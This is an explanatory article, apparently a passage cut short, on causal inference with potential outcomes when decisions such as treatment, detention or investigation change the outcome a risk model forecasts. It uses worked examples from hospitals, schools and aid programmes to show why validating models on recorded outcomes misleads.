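# Causal inference with potential outcomes when the decision changes the outcome

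## Decisions, outcomes and potential outcomes

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions. The potential-outcomes approach, one of its main frameworks, gives each person, field or town a separate outcome for every possible action, and defines the effect of an action as the difference between those outcomes. Statisticians first used the approach to analyse farm trials. Researchers now also apply it to decisions that judges, doctors and caseworkers make after seeing a computer forecast, where the decision can change the outcome that was forecast.

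Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient a 90 per cent chance of dying within the week, so the doctors start an aggressive treatment and the patient lives. The forecast may well have been right about what would have happened without the treatment, but it will count as an error when compared with the recorded outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will collapse within six hours, clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure holds. After enough such cases the model appears to overstate risk, and the models that prompt the most successful treatments can end up with the lowest measured accuracy. The reverse also happens when a forecast of a poor outcome leads doctors to withhold treatment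 and so comes true, a pattern that *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses.

Weather forecasts do not have this difficulty. Carrying an umbrella leaves the rain as it was, so the record of rainy and dry days is a fair test of the forecaster. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast the umbrella with a rain dance, whose whole purpose is to change the weather. They write the payoff π as a known function of a decision D and an outcome Y, and split the gain from changing the decision into two parts:

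dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂D)

The first term is the direct value of the decision at a given outcome, such as the value of an umbrella in heavy rain, and calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The second term contains ∂Y/∂D, the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating that effect requires causal knowledge. ∂Y/∂D is zero for the umbrella. ∂π/∂D is zero for the rain dance, because dancing has value only through the rain it brings.

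Few real decisions fit the umbrella case exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement in older Americans, where surgery is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. To keep this a forecasting problem, they had to exclude deaths in the first month, since the operation itself might have caused some of them. They also list bail as an umbrella case, because a judge needs to know how likely an arrestee is to commit a crime if released. That works if detention prevents all new crimes, because then only the outcome under release is unknown. However, Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, report that arrestees in their bail data could commit new crimes even in detention.

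### Notation and assumptions

Let D be the decision, with D = 1 if the decision-maker intervenes (treats the patient, detains the arrestee, investigates the family) and D = 0 for the baseline, usually doing nothing. Let Y be the recorded outcome, with Y = 1 if the bad event happens and Y = 0 if it does not. Let X be whatever the records hold about the person beforehand, such as age or test results. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that D belongs in the default description of any such system, though most predictive models relate Y to X and leave D out. Some settings need a finer division. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates the model's recommendation, the treatment the clinician intends and the treatment the patient receives, since any two can differ.

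Each person then has two potential outcomes. Y(0) is the outcome the person would have under the baseline, and Y(1) is the outcome the same person would have under the intervention. The effect of intervening on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). It equals −1 if the intervention prevents the bad event, +1 if it causes the event, and 0 if it makes no difference. The hospital forecast was about Y(0), while the patient's survival was the observed value of Y(1).

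An equation known as consistency links the potential outcomes to the record:

Y = D·Y(1) + (1 − D)·Y(0)

If D = 1, the second term vanishes and Y = Y(1). If D = 0, the first term vanishes and Y = Y(0). The equation assumes that "the intervention" is one thing. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* states this as a requirement that an exposure have the same effect on a person however the person came to receive it. This assumption can fail for supervised release before trial. Liu and colleagues point out that supervised release means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, while a pilot programme in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. An arrestee might reoffend under one programme and not the other, so "the outcome under supervised release" has no single value until we specify which programme D = 1 refers to.

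The notation also assumes no interference: one person's outcome does not depend on the decisions made about other people. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) defend this assumption for a child-welfare hotline, where investigating one case is unlikely to change the outcome of another. Siblings are an exception, so the researchers gave all the children in a family the same value of the decision. The assumption would be much harder to defend in an outbreak, because treating one person may keep another from falling ill. Without the assumption, each person has a potential outcome for every combination of decisions about everybody. With ten patients and two options, each patient has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 potential outcomes instead of two.

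Even when both assumptions hold, nobody ever sees Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Holland allows that someone who flicks a light switch may feel they know what the room would have looked like otherwise, but this assumes the light was not already flickering by itself. Laboratory scientists can often rely on similar assumptions by testing the same device twice or making two samples as alike as possible. Such assumptions are rarely justified for patients or defendants. The alternative is to estimate the average effect over many people instead of the effect on each person. This is possible because the average of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and different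 people can supply information about each average.

The idea of potential outcomes goes back to agricultural experiments. In a 1923 Polish paper, translated as *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments* (Splawa-Neyman, 1990), Jerzy Neyman gave every plot of a field an "unknown potential yield" for each crop variety. He pictured one urn per variety, with one ball per plot, where drawing a plot's ball from one urn removed that plot's balls from all the others. According to *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, the paper went largely unnoticed until the 1970s. Rubin (1974) then extended the approach beyond experiments in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. An earlier version, *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Experimental and Observational Studies* (1972), had advised researchers to randomise whenever they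 could, but accepted carefully controlled nonrandomised data as reasonable and often necessary. Holland named the framework "Rubin's model" and, writing before the translation appeared, traced the first explicit use of multiple potential responses to a later Neyman paper, from 1935.

### Ten patients

An invented example shows how the fundamental problem affects data. Ten patients arrive at a hospital, six in severe condition and four in mild condition. Y = 1 means death. The table lists the doctor's decision and both potential outcomes for each patient, although only an all-knowing observer could know both outcomes.

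| Patient | Condition | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | severe | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | severe | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | severe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | severe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | severe | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | severe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | mild | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | mild | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | mild | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | mild | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | |

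Six of the ten patients would die if the doctor treated nobody, and three would die if the doctor treated everybody. The true average effect is therefore 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, or three fewer deaths among the ten. No patient has an individual effect of −0.3, because the treatment saves patients 1, 2 and 5 and does nothing for the rest. Holland warns that an average like this may be irrelevant to the one patient a doctor is considering, even if it is estimated well.

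The hospital's records hold much less.

| Patient | Condition | D | Y(0) | Y(1) | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | severe | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | severe | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | severe | 1 | ? | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | severe | 1 | ? | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | severe | 0 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| 6 | severe | 0 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| 7 | mild | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | mild | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| 9 | mild | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| 10 | mild | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 |

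Two of the five treated patients died, and so did two of the five untreated patients. The naive comparison gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the treatment appears to have no effect, although it would halve deaths.

The full table shows where the effect went. The treated patients were in more danger to begin with: without treatment four of the five would have died, against two of the five whom the doctor left untreated. In symbols, with E for an average and the bar for "among those with",

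E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + { E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] }

The first term on the right is the effect of treatment on the people who received it, here 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The term in braces is the difference in danger between the two groups without treatment, here 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4. The two terms cancel in this example. Holland derives this formula for the special case in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone, and calls the left-hand side the "prima facie" causal effect.

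This problem is called confounding, which means that something that influences the decision also affects the potential outcomes. In the table, the confounder is severity, because the doctor treated four of the six severe patients and one of the four mild ones. The records include severity, so an analyst could compare treated and untreated patients within each severity group, which happens to give the right answer here. Records often omit a factor that influenced the decision. Liu and colleagues give the example of a judge or caseworker who relies partly on a person's demeanour, which no database holds. Assigning treatment at random would remove the link between severity and treatment on average, though with only ten patients, chance could still put most of the severe cases in one group.

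Confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. Suppose a second doctor somehow knows which patients the treatment would save, and treats only patients 1, 2 and 5. None of those three die, while three of the other seven do. The naive difference is now 0 − 3/7, or about −0.43, which overstates the true average effect of −0.3.

### What the decision cannot change

The columns for Y(0) and Y(1) are the same for both doctors. Only D and, as a result, Y differ. Patients 3, 4, 5 and 6 died under the first doctor, but patient 5 lived under the second. With either doctor, patient 5 would die without the treatment and survive with it.

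For this reason Imai and Jiang treat potential outcomes as characteristics that a person already has when the decision is made, like age or blood type. "Would die without treatment" is a property like the fragility of a wine glass, which is fragile whether or not anyone drops it. The decision determines which of the two potential outcomes we observe, but it doesn't change either of them. It does affect the recorded outcome Y, because D appears in the formula for Y, so Y describes partly the patient and partly what the doctor did. *Bayesian Causal Methods for Environmental Accountability Studies with Heterogeneous Effects* similarly treats the way an American county's air pollution would respond to a regulatory designation as an inherent characteristic of the county, whether or not the regulator makes the designation.

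This matters whenever we sort people by outcome, as most measures of accuracy and fairness do. If we sort the ten patients by Y under the first doctor, patients 1 and 8 are both survivors, although patient 1 would have died without treatment and patient 8 would have lived. A forecaster who had called patient 1 high-risk and patient 8 low-risk would be scored wrong on patient 1 and right on patient 8, though both forecasts were correct about Y(0). Sorting by Y(0) instead puts patients 1 to 6 in one group and patients 7 to 10 in another, whichever doctor decides. Sorting by the pair of potential outcomes also separates patient 1, whom treatment saves, from patient 3, whom it does not. Statisticians call the resulting groups principal strata.

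Some people are uncomfortable treating a patient's outcome as fixed in advance. The 2021 blog post *a counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* recounts a talk that divided patients into four fixed types: those who always die, those who always survive, those who die unless they take a drug and those who die only if they take it. Andrew Vickers, who heard the talk, replied that a panel on how treatment effects vary had instead started from baseline risk, so that each patient has some probability of dying and the drug changes it. This is often more natural in medicine, since much can happen by chance between the decision and the outcome.

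The two pictures agree on much of what follows. If chance plays a part after the decision, each patient comes to it with a probability of death under each option, and these probabilities still do not depend on which option the doctor picks. Averages such as the −0.3 in the table keep their meaning, and so does the risk of death without treatment. Claims about pairs, such as the share of patients whom treatment would save, depend more on the idea of fixed types, and we cannot check them directly against any record. Neyman faced the same problem in 1923. The formula for the precision of a comparison between two crop varieties required the correlation between their yields on the same plot, but no plot grows both. Neyman advised assuming a perfect correlation and accepting that the resulting margin of error might be too wide.

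## Choosing which outcome to predict

An analyst predicting "the patient's risk of death" first has to decide which treatment to assume. The phrase could mean the risk under the care such patients usually receive or the risk if the doctor does nothing, and the two can differ greatly. The analyst may also want to know a third quantity, how much a treatment would lower the risk.

### Four quantities

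For people with characteristics X, a model can aim at any of the following:

- E[Y | X], the risk under past decisions. This is how often the bad outcome occurred among such people, given whatever doctors or judges did for them.
- E[Y(0) | X], the baseline risk. This is how often the bad outcome would occur if all of them got the baseline decision.
- E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the average effect of intervening on them.
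- Pr(Y(0) = a, Y(1) = b | X), the probability of each pair of potential outcomes, where a and b are each 0 or 1.

The ten hospital patients show how these differ. Here X is the patient's condition. The first doctor treated patients 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the second treated only the three patients whom treatment would save.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the first doctor's decisions | 0.67 | 0 |
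| Risk under the second doctor's decisions | 0.50 | 0 |
| Baseline risk | 1 | 0 |
| Average effect of treatment | −0.50 | 0 |
| Probability of dying only if untreated | 0.50 | 0 |
| Probability of dying either way | 0.50 | 0 |

Only the risk under past decisions depends on who the doctor was. The consistency equation shows why:

E[Y | X] = E[Y(0) | X] + Pr(D = 1 | X) · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1, X]

The recorded risk is the baseline risk plus the share of people treated times the treatment's average effect on them. For the first doctor's severe patients, that is 1 + (4/6)(−0.5) = 0.67. A group looks safer in the records the more often doctors treat it and the better the treatment works.

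The risk under past decisions is the right target when practice will stay the same. For example, a hospital planning its intensive care beds for next winter can set Y = 1 for a patient who enters intensive care. It wants to know how many patients will do so if doctors carry on as before, not how many would without treatment.

A call worker at a child-welfare hotline decides whether to leave a family uninvestigated, so they need the baseline risk, which is the risk without an investigation. Coston and colleagues point out that a model fitted to all recorded outcomes will underestimate this risk for the kinds of families that investigations have helped in the past. If a clinic has ten places on a programme and wants to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible, the effect of intervening matters most.

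The probabilities of each pair of potential outcomes, with and without the intervention, give the most information. The average effect is the probability that the intervention causes the bad outcome minus the probability that it prevents it. An effect of −0.1 could therefore mean that a drug saves one patient in ten and kills nobody, or that it saves three in ten and kills two in ten. This difference matters to anyone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one.

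### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and send the low-risk ones home with antibiotics and advice to call if they felt no better. The methods ranged from logistic regression to neural networks, and the neural networks were the most accurate, according to slides by Caruana (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the project.

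Another of the methods produced rules that people could read, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana's talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that when the team showed this rule to the doctors, they considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Most pneumonia patients with asthma had probably gone straight into hospital, perhaps into intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death.

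The rule correctly described E[Y | X], but the decision to send someone home depended on E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome under home treatment. The two can rank patients in opposite orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 per cent of asthmatic patients and 12 per cent of other patients would die if treated at home. Doctors give intensive care to 90 per cent of the asthmatics, which cuts the risk of those treated by 20 percentage points, and to 20 per cent of the others, which cuts theirs by 10 points. The recorded death rates are then 25 − 0.9 × 20 = 7 per cent for asthmatics and 12 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 per cent for everyone else. A hospital that used these rates to choose whom to send home would start with the asthmatics, whose risk of death at home is about twice that of other patients.

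The doctors also suggested that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner when it gets worse. The benefit of seeking help early would belong in the baseline risk too, because these patients arrive early whether or not the hospital then admits them. Only the benefit of hospital treatment would disappear if the hospital sent them home. The recorded death rate reflects both benefits, and nobody can separate them from that rate alone.

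The team judged the neural networks unsafe for real patients and used logistic regression instead. A neural network trained on the same records could have picked up the asthma pattern, and others like it, without anyone noticing. A doctor can spot a suspicious rule in a readable model and remove it, but removing the asthma rule does not show how dangerous home treatment is for an asthmatic. Estimating that risk requires records of asthmatics whom doctors treated at home, and there may have been very few.

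### Treatment that begins after the forecast

In the pneumonia example, the decision came right after the forecast. But many medical forecasts cover years, and patients may start a treatment at any point in that time. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) sets out four ways of handling such treatment, adapted from European Medicines Agency guidance on stating exactly which quantity a clinical trial should estimate. Let T be the time until the bad event, V the time until treatment starts, and h the length of the forecast.

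- Ignoring treatment gives Pr(T ≤ h | X), the risk of the event whether or not the patient starts treatment.
- A composite outcome gives Pr(min(T, V) ≤ h | X), the risk that either the event or the treatment happens. This can make sense when treatment is a sign that the event was about to occur, as when surgeons reopen a blocked artery just before a heart attack.
- The "while untreated" risk is Pr(T ≤ h, T < V | X), the chance that the event happens before treatment starts. An example is the risk of dying on the waiting list for a liver.
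- The hypothetical risk is Pr(T(0) ≤ h | X), where T(0) is the time at which the event would happen if treatment never started. A couple deciding about IVF might want to know their chance of a natural pregnancy in this sense.

If Y = 1 means that the event happens by time h, then the risk ignoring treatment is E[Y | X] and the hypothetical risk is E[Y(0) | X]. Of the other two risks, one counts the start of treatment as an event and the other counts it as the end of the time at risk.

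van Geloven and colleagues estimated all four for 2,045 Dutch patients who began dialysis between 1997 and 2007. The bad event was death and the later treatment was a kidney transplant, which 749 of them received. These were the ten-year figures for a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood:

| Approach | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | Death if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |
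| Ignoring treatment | Death, with transplants as available in those years | 43% |
| While untreated | Death before receiving a transplant | 34% |
| Composite | Death or a transplant | 95% |

The researchers meant the models as an illustration and used only age and type of dialysis as predictors. Still, a website could present either 34 or 62 per cent as "the ten-year risk of death". A patient who asks about the future in general should probably hear the 43 per cent, because they may get a transplant, while one who asks what would happen without a transplant should hear the figure of about 60 per cent.

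For deciding whether to start the treatment, van Geloven and colleagues argue that only the hypothetical risk is suitable. The other three risks are accurate only if doctors keep treating patients as they did in the original data, and a prediction that guides treatment may change how doctors treat patients. Their example is QRISK3, a British model of the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. Its developers excluded people who already took statins but did not account for people who started statins later. If statins work, the model's estimate is lower than the risk without them, and a doctor who mistakes it for that risk may not treat people who need the drug.

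The hypothetical risk is also the hardest to estimate. Analysts often stop following a patient when treatment starts, as if the patient had dropped out of the study. This gives the right answer only if, among patients with the same predictors, those who got treatment would otherwise have faced the same risk as those who did not. It fails if doctors chose patients for transplants using blood tests taken after the forecast, unless the analyst has those results and corrects for them. In a review of 16 models of death on dialysis that van Geloven and colleagues cite, five models ended follow-up at transplantation, with no explanation of what this meant for the reported risk. Three counted deaths after a transplant, three excluded transplanted patients, and for the other five the handling of transplants was not reported.

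Guidance did little to prevent this. Van Geloven and colleagues noted in 2020 that TRIPOD, the reporting guideline for prediction models, had only one related item, which asked researchers to describe the treatments patients had received, if relevant. Researchers could follow it without making clear which risk their model predicted.

### The riskiest people and those who would benefit most

An agency with a perfect estimate of each person's baseline risk may still not know whom to help. An intervention cannot lower a risk by more than the risk itself, so someone with a 2 per cent chance of a bad outcome can gain at most two percentage points. But a high risk doesn't guarantee a large gain. Patients 3, 4 and 6 in the table of ten would certainly die without treatment, and treatment would not help them.

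*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) tests how much this matters using two experiments on more than 53,000 community-college students in New York. American students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. The experimenters sent a randomly chosen group extra texts and emails reminding them to renew, while the rest got only the colleges' usual emails. The reminders raised the share who filed by the June deadline from 37 to 43 per cent in 2017, and from 38 to 50 per cent in 2018.

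The researchers then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the colleges could have sent reminders to only half the students. They could estimate this without a new experiment, because any rule that picks half the students would pick some who had received reminders and pass over some who had not. Averaging the outcomes of these two groups, with weights that account for the chance of each assignment, estimates the filing rate under the rule. The researchers ranked each student without using that student's own outcome.

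| Rule for choosing half the students | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Random choice | Half |
| Largest effects estimated by a causal forest | About 68% |
| Largest effects estimated from baseline predictions | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students at greatest risk of missing the deadline would have worked less well than choosing students at random. It would have raised the share of students who filed from 36.5 per cent to only about 38.5 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent using a causal forest, a method that searches for groups of students whose responses to the reminder differ. Athey and colleagues suggest that a text message is unlikely to change the minds of students who are very unlikely to file. Some of these students had already left college, and the reminders had less effect on students who were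 no longer enrolled.

The rule in the last row of the table used a simple model, which assumed that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount. If that amount were 1.3, a reminder would raise a 50 per cent chance of filing to 56.5 per cent, but a 5 per cent chance to only 6.4 per cent and a 95 per cent chance to only 96.1 per cent, so students in the middle would gain most. The model probably did well because effects are much harder to estimate than risks. Even with 25,000 students, the causal forest's estimates were noisy and overstated how much effects varied. The intervals around 68 and 75 per cent overlap, so the ranking of those two rules is less certain than the finding that targeting the riskiest students failed.

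This doesn't mean it is always best to help those in the middle. A reminder is a weak intervention, and a year of tutoring might do most for the students furthest behind. Without an experiment, the colleges could not have known which students their reminders helped most.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Most agencies that target by risk have no such experiment. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied a state system that used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to predict whether the pupil would finish high school on time. The system labelled about 11 per cent of pupils high-risk and 6 per cent moderate-risk, and the state recommended that schools attend to the high-risk pupils first. Liu and colleagues add that the state ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without prescribing what schools should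 do about a high score or systematically recording what they did.

The predictions sorted pupils well. Among about 215,000 eighth-graders, 97 per cent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group. The ranking was less reliable across racial groups. In groups where 80 per cent of pupils went on to graduate, the system had predicted about a 35 per cent chance of graduating for White pupils and about 60 per cent for non-White pupils. A school that started with the pupils at highest predicted risk would therefore have reached these White pupils first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

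To find out whether the labels helped anyone, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off. These pupils were almost identical, except that those on one side were labelled high-risk and those on the other moderate-risk. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2 to 12, which is compatible with a large benefit or none. This estimate is also only for the effect of the label, which might have led to tutoring in one school and to nothing in another. An earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools found a small fall in chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

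Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual predictions. They built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. Of the 11 per cent of pupils this model ranked as most at risk, 68 per cent graduated, compared with 61 per cent of those picked by a model that also used individual data. If extra help raises every pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, except where that chance is already close to 100 per cent, it works equally well in either group. Targeting by school would be simpler and cheaper, but it would miss struggling pupils in good schools.

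The argument depends on the help having the same effect on both groups. Perdomo and colleagues found no clear differences in effect between the groups of pupils they could compare, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out differences like those among the New York students. The pupils picked by the school-based model had better attendance and test scores, and the researchers think these pupils might respond better to help. If they do, using that model's less accurate predictions would prevent more dropouts.

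### Why an agency might still choose the neediest

Preventing the most bad outcomes is not the only reasonable aim. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) examined the conflict between targeting need and targeting benefit in a cash-transfer programme in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, roughly three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending, to households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages. Using data from 4,749 eligible households, the researchers predicted how much each would consume without the money and how much the money would add. They then compared the poorest half with the half predicted to gain most.

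The poorest half of households and the half that gained most from the transfer overlapped but were far from the same. Consumption per person was 45 per cent lower in the poorest half, while the effect of the transfer on household consumption was 64 per cent larger in the half that gained most. Larger households tended both to be better off without the transfer and to gain more from it. The households that gained most were also more likely to have sought loans, which suggests that some had good uses for money but could not borrow it. Effects on an index of food security, however, were somewhat larger among the poorest. That may be because the index measures food per person and every household received the same sum, regardless of its size. The effect on total food consumption was again smaller among the poorest.

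Which household benefits most from a transfer depends partly on how much more an extra dollar is worth to a poorer household. Let C(0) and C(1) be a household's consumption without and with the transfer, and let W(c) be its welfare when it consumes c. The transfer raises the household's welfare by W(C(1)) − W(C(0)). Suppose one household's consumption would rise from 100 to 110 and another's from 200 to 216. The second gains more consumption, but if W is logarithmic, the first gains more welfare because its consumption rises by 10 per cent instead of 8.

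Across a conventional range of such welfare functions, Haushofer and colleagues found that the best choice of households always included at least as many of those that gained most as of the poorest. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting by poverty alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". The result depends on the statistical method, however. Ordinary regression wrongly predicted very large gains for some poor households, so a planner who relied on it could have seen much less conflict between helping the poorest and helping those who gain most.

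The case for targeting by need is stronger when help has similar effects on everyone, since the poorest then gain the most welfare from it. It is also stronger when a programme aims to bring everybody up to some minimum. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) allocates transfers by predicted consumption and assumes that a transfer leaves a household's other resources unchanged. A dollar then adds the same amount for every household, so the only unknown is how far each one falls short. This is a simplification, as the paper acknowledges, because transfers tend to raise what people earn from other sources.

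Sometimes the law or professional duty determines which outcome to predict. American child-welfare agencies have to respond whenever there is significant suspicion that a child is in danger, so Coston and colleagues accept that hotline workers should look for the riskiest cases. An agency could hardly ignore a child in grave danger on the grounds that its investigations tend to help other families more.

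A small effect can also be a reason to offer different help. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to the households that can make the most use of it, while working to remove whatever stops the poorest from benefiting. They mention households headed by women, migrants and minorities, who may lack the market opportunities that others have.

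## Why scores based on recorded outcomes mislead

Suppose an agency has built a model to predict baseline risk and wants to test it on new cases before using it. The usual test, known as validation, compares the model's predictions with what happened to the people in those cases. If some of them received an intervention that worked, even a perfect model of baseline risk will seem to make mistakes, and a worse model can score better.

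### Four measures of accuracy

A risk model gives each person a score s between 0 and 1. It flags people whose score is above some cut-off (Ŷ = 1) and leaves the rest unflagged (Ŷ = 0). Four measures are common:

- The true positive rate, or recall, is Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). This is the share of people with the bad outcome whom the model flagged.
- The false positive rate is Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), the share of people without the bad outcome whom the model flagged.
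- Precision is Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the share of flagged people who had the bad outcome.
- Calibration is the match between scores and frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, Pr(Y = 1 | s = r) is close to r, so about 30 per cent of people with a score of 0.3 have the bad outcome.

Coston and colleagues redefine all four with Y(0) in place of Y. Recall becomes Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 1), the share flagged among people who would have the bad outcome without the intervention. Precision becomes Pr(Y(0) = 1 | Ŷ = 1), and the other two change in the same way.

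The ten hospital patients show how far the two versions can differ. A perfect model of baseline risk flags patients 1 to 6, who would all die without treatment.

| | Measured on Y(0) | Measured on Y, first doctor | Measured on Y, second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The second doctor saves three patients and the first saves two, so the same model looks worse in the better doctor's hospital.

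Suppose a rival model flags only patients 3 to 6. Under the first doctor, these are exactly the patients who died, so the rival model scores perfectly on every measure based on Y. Its recall against Y(0) is 4/6, because it misses patients 1 and 2, who would have died without treatment. A hospital that chose between the models using its own records would pick the rival model. If the hospital's doctors then treated only flagged patients, patients 1 and 2 would die.

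### Averted cases

Patients 1 and 2 are averted cases under the first doctor: they received the treatment, would have died without it and survived with it. In symbols, an averted case has D = 1, Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. If we assume that the treatment never causes the bad outcome, Y differs from Y(0) only for averted cases. The gap in precision is then

Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1) = Pr(Y(0) = 1 | Ŷ = 1) − Pr(averted | Ŷ = 1)

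The same formula applies to calibration at each score. If a tenth of the people with a score of 0.6 are averted cases, a correct model will seem to overstate their risk by 10 percentage points. The gap is often largest at the highest scores, because doctors tend to treat the patients at highest risk.

For the false positive rate, the people with Y = 0 include both those who were never in danger and the averted cases. If w is the share of averted cases among people with Y = 0, then

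Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) = (1 − w) · Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 0) + w · Pr(Ŷ = 1 | averted)

Under the first doctor, w is 2/6. The perfect model flags both averted cases and nobody who was safe, so its false positive rate is 0.33. A model that failed to flag the averted cases would have a lower rate.

Recall has the opposite problem, because averted cases disappear from the group with Y = 1. If v is the share of averted cases among people with Y(0) = 1, then

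Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y(0) = 1) = (1 − v) · Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) + v · Pr(Ŷ = 1 | averted)

Recall measured on Y is only the first probability on the right-hand side, so a model can miss every averted case without lowering its recall. The rival model got a perfect result this way.

Coston and colleagues give the example of teachers who test a model that predicts which students will fail an exam, and who plan to use it to assign tutors. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the class has 20 boys and 20 girls, that eight of each would fail without a tutor, and that five of those eight boys get one. A perfect model flags exactly the 16 students who would fail without a tutor. The five tutored boys then pass and count as false positives, so the false positive rate is 5/17, or 29 per cent, for boys and zero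 for girls. The teachers might decide that the model exaggerates the risk for boys, although it correctly predicted who would fail without a tutor.

Giving girls the same access to tutoring would not necessarily remove the difference. In a second classroom, the sessions are at lunchtime and teachers assign them at random, but the tutor helps only boys. The model again appears to raise more false alarms about boys, because only boys become averted cases.

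### How large the error can be

Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, measured the error in simulated patients. They fitted a model to 1,000 untreated patients, tested it on 1,000 others, and repeated this 10,000 times. About 20 per cent of the test group would have had the bad outcome without treatment. Half the test group received a treatment that halved the odds of that outcome, and patients at higher risk were more likely to receive it.

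The test group had only 76 per cent as many bad outcomes as the model predicted. Without treatment, the ratio would have been 100 per cent. The model also seemed worse at ranking people, as its AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.63. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the bad outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When three-quarters of the test group received a stronger treatment, which cut the odds of a bad outcome by 70 per cent, the group had only 49 per cent as many bad outcomes as predicted.

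Pajouheshnia and colleagues advise against responding to such a ratio by lowering all the scores to match the records. In their example, this would turn a correct estimate of risk without treatment into one that is too low. If the model also had real faults, the adjustment could hide them.

### When the worse model comes first

To see whether recorded outcomes can rank two models in the wrong order, Coston and colleagues created a dataset in which they knew both potential outcomes. Each of the 100,000 cases had a number Z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and belonged to group A = 0 or A = 1 with equal probability. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The rules were:

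Pr(Y(0) = 1) = σ(Z − 0.5)

Pr(Y(1) = 1) = 0.1 · σ(Z − 0.5)

Pr(D = 1) = σ(Z − 0.5 + 1.6A)

Treatment removed 90 per cent of the risk in both groups. Cases at higher risk were more likely to receive it, and so were cases in group 1. Overall, 55 per cent of cases received treatment (40 per cent of group 0 and 71 per cent of group 1). The bad outcome would have occurred in 40 per cent of cases if nobody had received treatment and in 4 per cent if everybody had. The recorded rate was 17 per cent.

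We can use the three rules to calculate the recorded risk for people at different levels of baseline risk.

| Baseline risk | Recorded risk in group 0 | Recorded risk in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 11% | 8% |
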